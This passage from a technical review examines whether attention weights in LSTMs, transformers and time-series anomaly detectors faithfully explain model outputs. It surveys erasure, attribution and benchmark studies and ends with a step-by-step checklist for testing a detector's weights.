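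They considered convenience a weak argument for attention, because a program can compute a gradient with one extra line of code and one backward pass through the network. They also pointed to evidence that attribution methods are better than attention weights at identifying which words correspond in translation, where researchers had first used attention weights for this purpose. They accepted that attention is worth studying for other reasons, and that it might serve a different user with a different goal.

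Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that attribution methods are not always reliable. For example, deleting a word can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the word was important. They also noted that one score per word can't fully explain how a complicated network combines its inputs.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial words that determined the correct label, then checked that the trained models relied on them. A good explanation method should rank these words first. With an LSTM classifier, multiplying the gradient by the input always found the word when a single word determined the label. When the label depended on two words, this method found between 35% and 92% of them, depending on the task. Using the size of the gradient alone usually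 found only about half of them.

Jain and Wallace's gradient measure is closely related to the first of these methods, so their standard of comparison was itself imperfect. Bastings and colleagues' results support checking an attribution method before relying on it, but they don't show whether attention would have done better or worse, because the test did not include it.

### Retesting the first premise

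A low correlation between attention and attribution methods may not count against attention if the attribution methods make mistakes. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared five attribution methods with one another and with attention, and concluded that rank correlation does not measure the quality of an explanation. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) added that no one has shown that a single ideal ranking exists for the methods to agree on.

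This objection weakens the premise that Wiegreffe and Pinter did not challenge, though less for LSTMs than for other networks. Both papers found the lowest agreement in Transformers. In Jain and Wallace's BiLSTMs, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed fairly well with each other but less well with attention. This disagreement doesn't prove which measure was wrong.

Madsen and colleagues tested faithfulness without a standard ranking. They masked the 10% of words with the highest importance scores from a method, retrained the model, recalculated the importance of the remaining words, and repeated this until they had masked every word. If the method is faithful, accuracy should fall faster than when they mask words at random. Their score is 0% if the method does no better than random masking and 100% if the first step already removes all the useful information.

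Madsen and colleagues used BiLSTM classifiers and datasets from Jain and Wallace's study, and attention often did well. On the diabetes dataset, its faithfulness score was 67%, compared with 57% for the gradient and 11% for integrated gradients, the attribution method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. On IMDB reviews, attention scored 30% and integrated gradients 33%. On the shorter SST reviews, attention scored only 16%, compared with 38% for integrated gradients. They concluded that no method was best in every case and that researchers have to measure faithfulness for each combination of task and model.

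These scores are averages over networks trained from five random starts, so they describe how attention behaves in a type of network on a given task. An engineer explaining an alarm has only one trained detector, and its attention weights could explain its alarms better or worse than the average.

### What each side established

Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, showed that a large attention weight doesn't necessarily mark an influential input when a recurrent encoder precedes the attention layer. Serrano and Smith's evidence is more direct because it doesn't depend on agreement with another importance measure. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the trained weights aren't meaningless just because other weights can produce the same output, and that the trained weights can contain useful information about the task. None of these papers showed that attention in LSTMs is faithful or unfaithful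 in general.

By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that whether it is depends on the dataset and the model. They also agreed that both of their searches had found alternative weights, with differing success, and that different valid experiments can lead to different views of the same weights.

Research on the question has since moved largely to Transformers but has not settled it. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the explanatory value of attention weights as contested. The question is hard to settle partly because researchers measure faithfulness in different ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite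 orders, so anyone who calls a detector's weights faithful needs to state which test the weights passed.

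## Why a large weight can have little influence

In many of the text experiments, researchers shuffled or erased large attention weights and the output barely changed. This can happen because a weight is only one factor in how much an item contributes to the output. The contribution also depends on the vector the weight multiplies and on the layers before and after the attention layer.

### Short vectors and opposing vectors

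In the context vector c = Σⱼ aⱼ hⱼ, each weight aⱼ multiplies a vector hⱼ, which is a list of numbers with a length and a direction. Suppose three items have vectors of two numbers each.

| Item | Attention weight | Vector | Weighted vector | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | (0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 10% |
| Q | 0.3 | (2, 2) | (0.6, 0.6) | 120% |
| R | 0.2 | (−1, −0.5) | (−0.2, −0.1) | −30% |

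The weighted vectors add up to (0.5, 0.5). P has half the attention but supplies only a tenth of the result, because its vector is short. R has a negative contribution because its vector points away from the sum and cancels part of Q's. An LSTM can produce vectors as short as P's because its output gate can keep every number in the hidden state close to zero.

The last column uses a formula from Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*:

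contributionⱼ = aⱼ × (length of hⱼ / length of c) × cos(angle between hⱼ and c)

The cosine is 1 for a vector in the same direction as the sum, 0 for one at right angles to it and −1 for one in the opposite direction. The contributions always add up to 100%.

Moving weight between two equal vectors doesn't change the context vector. In general, moving weight δ from item i to item j changes the context vector by δ(hⱼ − hᵢ). When a plant runs steadily, the hidden states for neighbouring seconds may be almost the same. Moving 0.3 of the weight between two states that differ by 0.01 changes the context vector by only 0.003, although the heat map looks quite different. The contribution formula doesn't show this, because it divides the credit among identical vectors in proportion to their weights.

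Kobayashi and colleagues measured the effect of vector length in BERT, a transformer language model, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to the marker that separates two passages, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was only −0.06 for ordinary words, so short vectors offset large weights mostly for markers and punctuation. But BERT also gave common words shorter vectors without giving them smaller weights, and a heat map of the weights would not show that.

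Cunningham and Cirone tested whether accounting for vector length and direction makes attention a better guide to importance. They used four language models with seven or eight billion parameters and ranked the tokens (words or parts of words) in each text by several measures. They then set the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and separately those of the lowest-ranked, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. If a measure is good, zeroing its highest-ranked tokens should worsen predictions a lot, and zeroing its lowest-ranked tokens only a little. Raw attention did worst, attention multiplied by vector length did better, and a measure that also took direction into account did best.

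In one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in contributions among tokens after the first. Attention and length together explained 58%, and attention and direction together explained 83%. Length and direction without attention explained only 2%. The weight was therefore an essential part of the contribution, but a poor substitute for the whole contribution. These figures come from breaking down a formula, so they aren't independent evidence that the formula is faithful.

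The first token of a text is an extreme case. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it received 63% of the attention but made only 24% of the contribution. Cunningham and Cirone report 71% and 14% for the eight-billion-parameter model, but they list the same figures for the three-billion-parameter model, so one row may be a copying error.

A token that contributes little can still be important. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's vector towards zero, predictions steadily worsened. They found that this vector points away from those of the other tokens and cancels some of the noise that many small weights let through. Their main removal test excluded such tokens. When they included them, removing the tokens with the most attention broke the models immediately. By the test's standard, this result supports raw attention, although Cunningham and Cirone treat it as a failure to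 find the meaningful words.

### What a weight on a hidden state refers to

Even if an attention weight correctly measures the contribution of a hidden state, the state may contain little of the second it is named after. Suppose a simple recurrent network with one sensor keeps 80% of its previous state and adds 20% of the new reading:

hₜ = 0.8 hₜ₋₁ + 0.2 xₜ

If the state starts at zero, the reading at second 12 accounts for only 21% of the total weight on readings in h₁₂, and the readings from the 11 earlier seconds account for the other 79%. If xₜ is the average of six sensors, each sensor's reading at second 12 accounts for less than 4%.

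Equal attention weights therefore don't give the readings equal influence. If each of 20 states has a weight of 0.05, the reading at second 1 has a total weight of 0.049 in the context vector and the reading at second 20 has 0.010, because the first reading contributes to all 20 states and the last to only one.

After the attention weight for one second is erased, that second's reading still reaches the context vector through later hidden states. Suppose sensor data go wrong at second 4. With equal attention weights, that second's reading has a total weight of 0.049. If an engineer sets the attention weight on h₄ to zero and rescales the others, the reading still has a total weight of 0.041 through h₅ to h₂₀. An erasure test would therefore show a small effect even if the reading mattered a great deal.

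In this example, an engineer could correct for the mixing because the network always keeps 80% of its state. In a real LSTM, the gates change that proportion from second to second, so no fixed correction works. IMV-LSTM avoids mixing readings from different sensors by keeping a separate state for each sensor, but each state still mixes readings from different seconds.

### How RETAIN combines weights with inputs

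Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, avoided the mixing by using recurrent networks only to compute the attention weights. Their model predicts heart failure from a patient's medical visits, each recorded as a set of codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures. It processes the records in five steps:

1. A matrix turns the codes of each visit into a vector, without using any other visit.
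2. One recurrent network reads the visits from latest to earliest and produces a weight α for each visit. These weights sum to 1.
3. A second recurrent network produces a list of weights β for each visit, one for each number in the visit's vector. They range from −1 to 1.
4. The model multiplies each visit's vector by its β weights, entry by entry, then by α, and adds up the results.
5. A final layer multiplies the sum by a list of numbers W and converts the result into a probability.

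Choi and colleagues call the β weights variable-level attention, but each one applies to a coordinate of the visit's vector and not to a single medical code. To get one number per code, they combine everything that lies between the code and the output:

contribution of code k at visit j = αⱼ × W · (βⱼ ⊙ eₖ) × xⱼₖ

Here eₖ is the vector for code k, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and xⱼₖ is 1 if the visit's record includes the code and 0 if it does not. Suppose W is (2, 1) and a patient has one relevant code at an older visit and another at a recent one:

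older visit: 0.6 × (2 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 × 1) = 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

recent visit: 0.3 × (2 × 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.4) × 0.5) = 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42

The older visit has twice the attention weight, but its code contributes less than half as much. A contribution can also be negative. When Choi and colleagues added two heart medications to one patient's record, the medications had negative contributions and the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%.

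The calculation works because, once the attention weights are known, the model gets from the codes to the final score only by multiplying by fixed numbers and adding. The contributions plus a constant therefore equal the score exactly, and the model converts that score into a probability. This simplicity barely reduced accuracy. RETAIN's AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients with the disease above those without it, was 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression.

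RETAIN's weights also affect its output. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the same patient's visits, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%. The visit vectors don't depend on order, so the change must have come through the α and β weights. This example covers only one patient, but it shows how a design can force information to pass through attention.

The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, but they also depend on the codes. Suppose deleting the recent code raises the older visit's weight from 0.6 to 0.8. The older code then contributes 0.24, which is now the whole score. The score has fallen from 0.60 by 0.36, not by the 0.42 that the formula assigned to the recent code. The contributions correctly account for the score the model produced, but they don't show what score it would produce for a different record.

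Because the formula multiplies by the input value, it can also give a faulty reading a contribution of 0. This happens if an engineer has rescaled the readings to run from 0 to 1 and a sensor is stuck at its minimum. Measuring each reading from its normal value would avoid this.

### What a nonlinear decoder breaks

An autoencoder's decoder usually contains nonlinear functions such as tanh, so the separate effects of contributions to the context vector don't sum to the output. Suppose two sensors each contribute 1 to a number in the context vector and the decoder outputs its tanh. Together they give tanh(2) = 0.964, while either alone gives tanh(1) = 0.762. Removing one sensor lowers the output by only 0.202, and the two separate effects add up to 0.404, less than half of the output. The rest can't be attributed to either sensor alone.

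Even with a linear decoder, a RETAIN-style contribution would not depend on the actual reading, a weakness that Idé and Abe found in other attribution methods. Suppose the other sensors bring a reconstruction to 0.5 and sensor A adds 0.4. A's contribution is 0.4 whatever the actual reading is, but A lowers the squared error from 0.16 to 0 if the reading is 0.9 and raises it from 0 to 0.16 if the reading is 0.5.

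There would also be many more contributions to interpret. RETAIN predicts one number per patient here, whereas a detector with a 20-second window and six sensors reconstructs 120 readings. Each reading could contribute to each reconstruction, which makes 14,400 contributions per window.

### Layers that ignore, undo or bypass attention

A layer after the attention step may not use everything in the context vector. Suppose a change in the weights moves the context vector from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.9). If the decoder uses only the first number, its output stays the same. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) makes the related theoretical point that a representation can contain all the information needed for a prediction, yet the prediction can still be poor if the final layer uses that information incorrectly.

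A later layer can also undo the differences between weights. Some designs multiply each sensor's reading by its attention weight and pass the results on separately. A reading of 0.5 with a weight of 0.05 then has the same effect as one with a weight of 0.5 if the next layer multiplies the first by 20 and the second by 2:

0.5 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5

However, the next layer's multipliers are the same for every window, so they can't undo a change in weight during a fault. If the first weight rises from 0.05 to 0.10, that sensor's effect doubles. A change from a sensor's normal weight is therefore better evidence that its influence has changed than the size of the weight is.

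In some autoencoders, information can reach the decoder without passing through the attention layer at all. For example, a decoder may receive the encoder's last hidden state as well as the context vector. Suppose it computes a reconstruction as follows:

x̂ = 0.1 c + 0.9 h₂₀

If the attention weights change enough to move c from 0.55 to 0.75, the reconstruction changes by only 0.02. The last hidden state can hold information from the whole window, so most of what the decoder uses may bypass the attention weights. Training doesn't prevent this, because either route can produce a good reconstruction. RETAIN has no route that bypasses the weights, since the weighted sum is the only input to its final layer. An engineer can check the detector's code for connections between encoder and decoder that skip the attention layer.

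### Redirecting attention in language models

One way to test whether attention weights influence behaviour is to change them in a working model. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* reports such an experiment, based on the hypothesis that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help language models carry information from earlier words. If so, directing more attention to them might help the models use distant context.

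The researchers added a constant to the alignment scores of these tokens before the softmax, in every layer and head. The largest constant raised the attention the tokens received by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. A three-billion-parameter Llama model got worse by up to five points, though this result comes from only two random seeds.

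The null results are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The shift was also small in absolute terms, with the average weight in the smaller Llama model rising from 0.0112 to 0.0139. A shift of 0.0027 changes a context vector by only 0.0027 times the difference between the vectors involved, although such changes could build up over many tokens and layers.

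Adding new commas at clause boundaries did less harm than adding random words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the random words reduced the probability of the correct word about four times as much as the commas did. The researchers' explanation is that a new comma gets its own hidden state, computed from the words before it, while redirecting attention only reweights existing states. This is consistent with how attention combines weights and vectors. But the random words also went into random positions, so position may account for some of the difference.

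The study also argues that a faster decline in attention with distance doesn't predict worse recall, but its main comparison suggests the opposite. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 90% in the smaller Llama model and by 82% in OPT-1.3B. Llama ranked the correct name first in 58.5% of trials, compared with 84% for OPT. The model whose attention fell further did worse, as one would expect if attention mattered. Two models are too few to settle the question.

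### Useful weights without much influence

Attention did much better in a study of translation that measured how much information the weights contain. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) applied eight attribution methods to two trained translation models, Marian-MT and mBART. Each method produced a map of how strongly each source word related to each word of the translation. They then trained a new model, the student, using the maps to adjust its attention, and assumed that better maps would help it translate better.

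The table shows some of the German–English results in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. In these runs, the researchers multiplied the student's alignment scores by the map.

| Map given to the student | From Marian-MT | From mBART |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 |
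| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 |

Value zeroing sets one token's vector to zero, leaves the attention weights alone and measures how much the result changes. GradientSHAP combines gradients with SHAP values. With Marian-MT, attention was as useful as value zeroing and far more useful than either gradient method. Random maps lowered the score to 23.0, so the gains depended on the maps' content.

The student's scores do not reflect translation ability alone, because the maps carried information about the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed each map from both the source sentence and its correct translation, and they gave the student these maps during testing too. They also found that the most helpful maps were those that another transformer could most easily learn to reproduce, which may favour attention because transformers produce it themselves. The effect also depended on where they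 applied the maps. When they used Marian-MT's attention maps in the part of the student that links the translation to the source, the German–English score fell, in one case from 25.8 to 15.7.

The mBART results show why the vectors matter as well as the weights. mBART put most of its attention on the last source token, whatever word it was translating. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues added the attention map to the student's scores instead of multiplying by it, the student scored 25.0, slightly worse than with no map. With value zeroing, it scored 43.4. If the last token adds little to the translation, like the separator in BERT, value zeroing would give it a low score despite its large weight.

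These results are compatible because a weight can contain information without having much influence. A network compares items to compute its weights, so the weights can show which source word matches a translated word. Each item's effect on the output also depends on its vector and the later layers. Cunningham and Cirone measured this effect, and the experiment on redirecting attention tested it less directly.

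A detector's attention weight could also identify the faulty sensor correctly while having almost no effect on the anomaly score. Suppose a fault raises a sensor's feature-level weight from 0.167 to 0.35, and this changes the context value c by 0.1. In the decoder that takes only a tenth of its output from c, the reconstruction changes by 0.01.

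## What experiments on time series found

Researchers who work with time series can generate their own data, so they know exactly which series influences which, and after how long. In most of the text experiments, nobody knew in advance which words ought to matter. Barić and colleagues used generated time series to check four forecasting networks with attention weights.

### Ten datasets with known rules

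Each of their ten datasets follows fixed rules, in most cases with random noise added. One contains five unrelated series, and each value is the average of two earlier values of the same series:

xₜ = ½ xₜ₋₃ + ½ xₜ₋₇ + noise

To forecast one of these series, a network needs only that series' own values at lags 3 and 7. Correct feature-level weights would therefore be highest for the series itself, and time-level weights would be highest for those two lags.

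Two of the four networks, DA-RNN and IMV-LSTM, are the forecasters described earlier. The third, seq2graph, processes each series with a recurrent network and then applies attention across the series. The fourth, TCDF, uses convolutions, which combine values from nearby time steps. It multiplies each input series by one trained number and discards the series whose numbers are too low. These numbers are the same for every window, so they can't change when a fault occurs.

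Barić and colleagues trained each network three to ten times, averaged the attention weights over the runs and compared the resulting heat maps with the known rules. They did not calculate a correctness score, and they examined the weights on only some datasets. The table summarizes their findings for the feature-level weights. A dash means they reported no specific result or the network's design made the comparison impossible.

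| Data | seq2graph | TCDF | IMV-LSTM | DA-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated series | Almost equal weights | Correct, but often no relation found | Correct | – |
| Two series that drive each other | Favours the first series for both | Same series for both | Correct, with low confidence | – |
| One series that drives all five | – | – | – | Almost equal weights |
| Four series, two with a rule that switches | – | Wrong for those two | Wrong for those two | – |
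| 100 magnetic spins on a grid | – | – | Correct | – |
| Three chaotic series | – | – | Correct for two | – |

On the unrelated series, seq2graph's average weights ranged from 0.18 to 0.22, where an even share would be 0.20, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.05. The weights showed no relation between the series. On the two series that drive each other, TCDF picked the first series as the source of both in 70% of runs and the second in the other 30%.

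The time-level weights were worse. In seq2graph they tended to be larger near the start of the window, and in IMV-LSTM and DA-RNN near the end, regardless of the true lags. Barić and colleagues suspect that the recurrent layers cause this. TCDF usually gave a single lag, which was almost always wrong. IMV-LSTM correctly gave more weight to the latest step for the magnetic spins, but a general bias towards the end of the window would have produced the same result.

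### Accurate forecasts with wrong weights

The next table gives the mean squared forecast errors, multiplied by 1,000. The last column is for ES-RNN, a network without attention that forecasts each series using only that series' past values.

| Data | DA-RNN | IMV-LSTM | seq2graph | TCDF | ES-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated series | 1.50 | 1.8 | 11 | 20 | 1.50 |
| Two series that drive each other | 0.244 | 0.238 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.45 |
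| One series that drives all five | 2.29 | 1.38 | 2.0 | 5 | 17.8 |
| Rule that switches | 286 | 258 | 180 | 300 | 250 |
| Magnetic spins | 335 | 269 | – | 348 | – |
| Three chaotic series | 2 | 0.09 | 6 | 30 | – |

Barić and colleagues conclude that most of the networks forecast well but often gave wrong explanations, and that only IMV-LSTM did well at both. For the two series that drive each other, seq2graph's error was only a third higher than IMV-LSTM's, but its weights pointed to the wrong series in one of the two forecasts. Low error on healthy data is therefore poor evidence that a detector's weights are right.

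Even IMV-LSTM's results are mixed. Its error on the spin data was 269, slightly worse than the 250 that a constant guess of 0.5 would give on the same scale if the spins are coded 0 and 1, as Barić and colleagues describe.

A wrong weight in this benchmark can also be faithful, because Barić and colleagues compared the weights with the rule that generated the data, not with what the network did. On the data with a switching rule, IMV-LSTM's weights attributed two series to their own past, although other series determined them. But ES-RNN, which can only use a series' own past, had a slightly lower error than IMV-LSTM. IMV-LSTM may also have forecast those two series from their own past, in which case its weights faithfully described a network that had not learned the rule.

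The chaotic series follow the logistic map, a simple formula whose behaviour depends on a constant r. At r = 1.5 the series settle at a single value, which is easy to predict, and IMV-LSTM's weights were completely wrong. The weights improved as r rose and the series became harder to predict. Barić and colleagues reason that a network doesn't need to learn the true relations between series when the data are easy to predict. Sensors in a plant that runs steadily may be just as easy to predict, so training might not teach a detector which sensors depend on one another.

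DA-RNN, by contrast, gave almost equal weights to all five series where one series drives them all. Its error was about an eighth of ES-RNN's, so it probably used the driving series. Some weight on the other series is reasonable because they contain delayed copies of the driving one. But a later layer can amplify one of the weighted readings, so equal weights don't establish that the model used the series equally.

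### A spike that attention ranked too low

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, did score attention numerically. Their simplest dataset has three series that spike occasionally, and a label that changes from 0 to 1 as soon as the first series spikes. The correct explanation is a single reading, the value of the first series at the moment of its spike. This setup is closer to a sensor fault than anything in the forecasting benchmark.

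One study compared attention scores from RETAIN, a network designed for medical records, with methods that explain an ordinary recurrent classifier. It used AUROC, which here is the probability that an important reading ranks above an unimportant one, so a random ranking scores 0.5. In the two harder datasets, a hidden state determines which series matters, and the important readings occur when that state changes.

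| Method | Spikes | Hidden states | Harder hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN's attention | 0.249 | 0.510 | 0.521 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.565 | 0.545 |
| Replacing a reading with another value from the data | 0.942 | 0.554 | 0.590 |
| FIT, Tonekaboni and colleagues' own method | 0.968 | 0.798 | 0.720 |

On the harder datasets, attention and most of the other methods scored close to chance. On the spike data, attention did far worse than chance, while every other method scored above 0.92. Tonekaboni and colleagues also removed the readings that each method ranked highest and filled the gaps with the previous values. The classifier's AUROC fell by 0.323 when they used FIT's ranking and by 0.001 when they used RETAIN's.

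A score of 0.249 means that the important reading usually had a low rank. Reversing the ranking would give 0.751, so looking for low weights would have worked much better, though still not as well as the other methods. The score varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.168. RETAIN is also a separate network from the classifier that the other methods explained, so some of the gap in scores may reflect how well each network learned the task.

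Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) report in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* that the link between attention weights and importance was unclear in their time series experiments.

### Erasing weights in a clinical forecaster

The best recent evidence for attention comes from a network that forecasts irregular measurements, such as blood tests taken hours apart. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, tested it on Physionet, a set of intensive-care records with 37 variables. For each variable, the network stores the latest value, the time since that measurement and the latest slope. One attention layer combines the values across variables and another combines the slopes. The forecast adds both results to the variable's last value:

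forecast = last value + contribution from values + contribution from slopes

Joshi and Hauskrecht ran an erasure test like Serrano and Smith's. For every forecast, they erased the three largest weights in each attention layer and recorded the change in squared error, then did the same with the three smallest.

| Weights erased | Change in mean squared error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
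| Three largest | +0.0417 | 0.0415 to 0.0420 |
| Three smallest | −0.0000112 | −0.0000119 to −0.0000105 |

The normal error was 0.00226, so erasing the largest weights made it about 19 times as large. If the weights were unrelated to the forecasts, the two erasures should have had similar effects. The result is also much clearer than in the text classifiers, perhaps because each vector that enters CVTA's attention layers comes from one variable, and no recurrent network mixes the vectors first.

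The effect varied greatly between variables. The error became 131 times as large for blood oxygen saturation, but rose by only 43% for the liver enzyme ALT and 19% for the heart marker troponin I.

The test supports the conclusion that large weights matter inside the attention layers, which is narrower than Joshi and Hauskrecht's claim that the weights are faithful to the prediction. Part of the difference between erasing large and small weights is due to arithmetic. In one of their case studies, a creatinine forecast, the three largest weights add up to 0.91. Erasing them multiplies every remaining weight by 11 and gives the next layer a mixture unlike those it normally receives. Erasing three weights close to zero barely changes the mixture, whatever vectors they multiply.

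Unlike Serrano and Smith, Joshi and Hauskrecht did not compare attention with random or gradient-based rankings, so their result can't show whether attention finds the most influential variables or only some influential ones.

The test also misses information that bypasses the attention layers. In the creatinine example, the last measurement was 8.89 and the forecast was 9.34, and the attention layers supplied only the difference of 0.45. Erasing creatinine's attention weight does not remove its last measurement from the forecast, so the test understates how much the forecast depends on that measurement.

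A more basic limit for fault detection is that CVTA's attention weights do not depend on the measured values. CVTA computes them only from each variable's identity, whether it has been measured and how long ago. If an instrument started to report false values at its usual times, its weights would stay the same, even if they passed every erasure test.

### Attention as evidence of causes in a water plant

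Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, studied a detector that does look for faults. They trained it on normal data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, built for security research. They ran it on a recording that contains 41 attacks. For each alarm, they flagged the three components with the largest reconstruction errors. They used attention to show how those components were connected to the rest of the plant, not to choose them.

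The researchers drew a link for each attention weight of at least 0.1 that began or ended at a flagged component. They compared these links by hand with the plant's documentation and with published maps of its causal relations. The detector raised alarms for 20 attacks, and in 15 of them the flagged components included one that the attackers had targeted.

In the paper's summary, 12 of the 20 attacks have correct or partly correct causal links. In its attack-by-attack table, all 20 do, with eight graded correct and 12 partly correct. The grading was lenient, since a link could get partial credit if it ran in the wrong direction, skipped a step or merely connected components in the right part of the plant.

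In one of the attacks graded correct, the attackers switched on a pump, and the three largest errors belonged to a flow meter and two valves. The attention links from the flow meter led to the pump, but also to a second pump, two valves and a pressure sensor. As in Deng and Hooi's example, attention linked a healthy component with a large error to the true source, but the source was one of several candidates.

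It is hard to tell how impressive the overall result is, because Koistinen and colleagues did not grade random links for comparison, and some random links would also look sensible in a closely connected plant. They also describe themselves as "non-experts in the system domain", and their explanations of each graph refer to the known target of the attack. Blind grading by plant engineers would be more convincing.

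Without information about the plant's layout, attention often linked pumps and valves that behaved alike but had no causal connection. Koistinen and colleagues therefore added a simple map of the layout to the alignment scores, and most of the spurious links disappeared. This may make the graphs more useful to an operator. But because the map influences the weights, agreement between the weights and the layout is weaker evidence that the network learned the plant's causal structure from the data.

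The study tests whether the links look right to someone who knows how the plant works, which is closer to plausibility. It doesn't test faithfulness, because it didn't erase or change any attention weights.

### Tests against labelled faulty sensors

The most direct test would be to rank the sensors by attention weight alone during many known faults and count how often the faulty sensor ranks first. No published study appears to have done this on a standard benchmark. The reactor study comes closest, because Vasili and colleagues knew which sensors they had falsified. However, it covers only three short test recordings and reports no hit rate.

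PCGAT may be an exception. According to Koistinen and colleagues, this detector locates anomalies through attention patterns in graphs of the physical process and its controllers. However, its designers warn that weights learned purely from data may not match the real causes.

Other studies come near the question without answering it:

- *Enhanced Fault Detection and Cause Identification Using Integrated Attention Mechanism* (2024) treats the features with the most attention as the causes of industrial faults. For its first fault these are features 0, 3 and 43, while in normal operation features 39 and 40 stand out. The change between the two conditions is informative, but a plot of the weights can't confirm that those features caused the fault.
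- In *Multivariate Time-series Anomaly Detection via Graph Attention Network* (2020), researchers labelled root causes from incident records and measured how well their detector ranked them. They ranked the features by anomaly score, not by attention weight. They credit the attention layer for much of the success, but the ranking tests the whole detector.
- *Correlation-aware Spatial-Temporal Graph Learning for Multivariate Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes a detector that learns a graph of related sensors, which is not the same as attention weights. Adding the anomaly scores of each sensor's neighbours to its own improved the ranking of root causes on SWaT and WADI, the two water datasets. It did not help on SMD, a third dataset, where the variables that behave abnormally are themselves the root causes.

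The last result suggests that information about related sensors helps identify a faulty sensor when the largest error tends to fall on a healthy sensor that depends on it, but can hinder this when the faulty sensor already has the largest error.

### From forecasting to reconstruction

Most of this evidence comes from networks that predict a later value or a label, whereas an autoencoder reproduces the readings it has just received. Some of the findings should still apply to autoencoders. An LSTM mixes time steps in either task, so detectors also risk having time-level weights that are skewed towards one end of the window. A low reconstruction error on normal data is also no better evidence of whether the weights are faithful than a low forecast error is.

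IMV-LSTM's good results don't show that similar weights in an autoencoder would recover the relations between sensors. When two series drive each other, a forecaster has to use one to predict the other, but an autoencoder receives both as input and can reproduce each from itself if its latent code is large enough. Weights that ignored the relation between the series would therefore be wrong for the forecaster but could be faithful for the autoencoder.

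The forecasting benchmarks also contain no sensor that works during training and fails afterwards. They test whether weights reflect normal relations, but an engineer needs to know how the weights respond when those relations break. Tonekaboni and colleagues' spikes don't show this either, because their classifier learned from labelled examples that one particular spike mattered, and a detector trained on normal data has no such labels.

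Erasure results also need to be interpreted differently for autoencoders than for forecasters. Erasing a useful weight in a forecaster should increase the error, but erasing a faulty sensor's weight in an autoencoder can raise or lower it. In the earlier toy autoencoder, sensor C reads 3 and the two healthy sensors read 1. Erasing C's weight raises the anomaly score from 3.52 to 4 if the weight is 0.6, but lowers it from 5.28 to 4 if the weight is 0.8. The weight influences the score in both cases, although only the first would look like CVTA's result.

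## Testing a detector's attention weights step by step

Whether a particular detector's weights are trustworthy may depend on the design, the data and the random start of training, so an engineer has to test the trained detector itself instead of relying on published results. The table lists seven steps for doing this, several adapted from the 2019 experiments on text classifiers.

| Step | What to measure | Result that counts against the weights |
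|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the weights on held-out normal windows | Mean and spread of each sensor's weight | Normal variation as large as the change during faults |
| 2. Insert faults into copies of normal recordings | How often the weights flag the faulty sensor | Success near chance, or only on a few kinds of fault |
| 3. Retrain with every weight fixed at the even share | Detection with and without learned weights | Equal weights detect as well |
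| 4. Retrain from several random starts | How often the copies flag the same sensor | Copies flag different sensors for the same fault |
| 5. Erase and shuffle the weights | Change in the anomaly score | No more change than for randomly chosen weights |
| 6. Replace the flagged sensor's readings | Fall in the anomaly score | No larger fall than for randomly chosen sensors |
| 7. Rank the sensors by reconstruction error on the same faults | How often the faulty sensor has the largest error | The error ranking does as well or better |

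### Locating a fault and explaining an alarm

These results test two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The weights locate faults reliably if the flagged sensor is usually the faulty one. They explain alarms faithfully if the flagged sensor's readings raised the anomaly score and the weights contributed to the increase.

For example, in the earlier decoder that takes only a tenth of its output from the attention layer, a weight can identify the faulty sensor while having almost no effect on the score. A technician could still use that weight to find the fault. Conversely, suppose a cooling pump fails and a working thermometer records the rise in temperature. If the thermometer has the largest weight, erasing that weight changes the score, and replacing the thermometer's readings ends the alarm, then the weights have explained the alarm correctly. But a technician sent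 to repair the thermometer will find nothing wrong with it.

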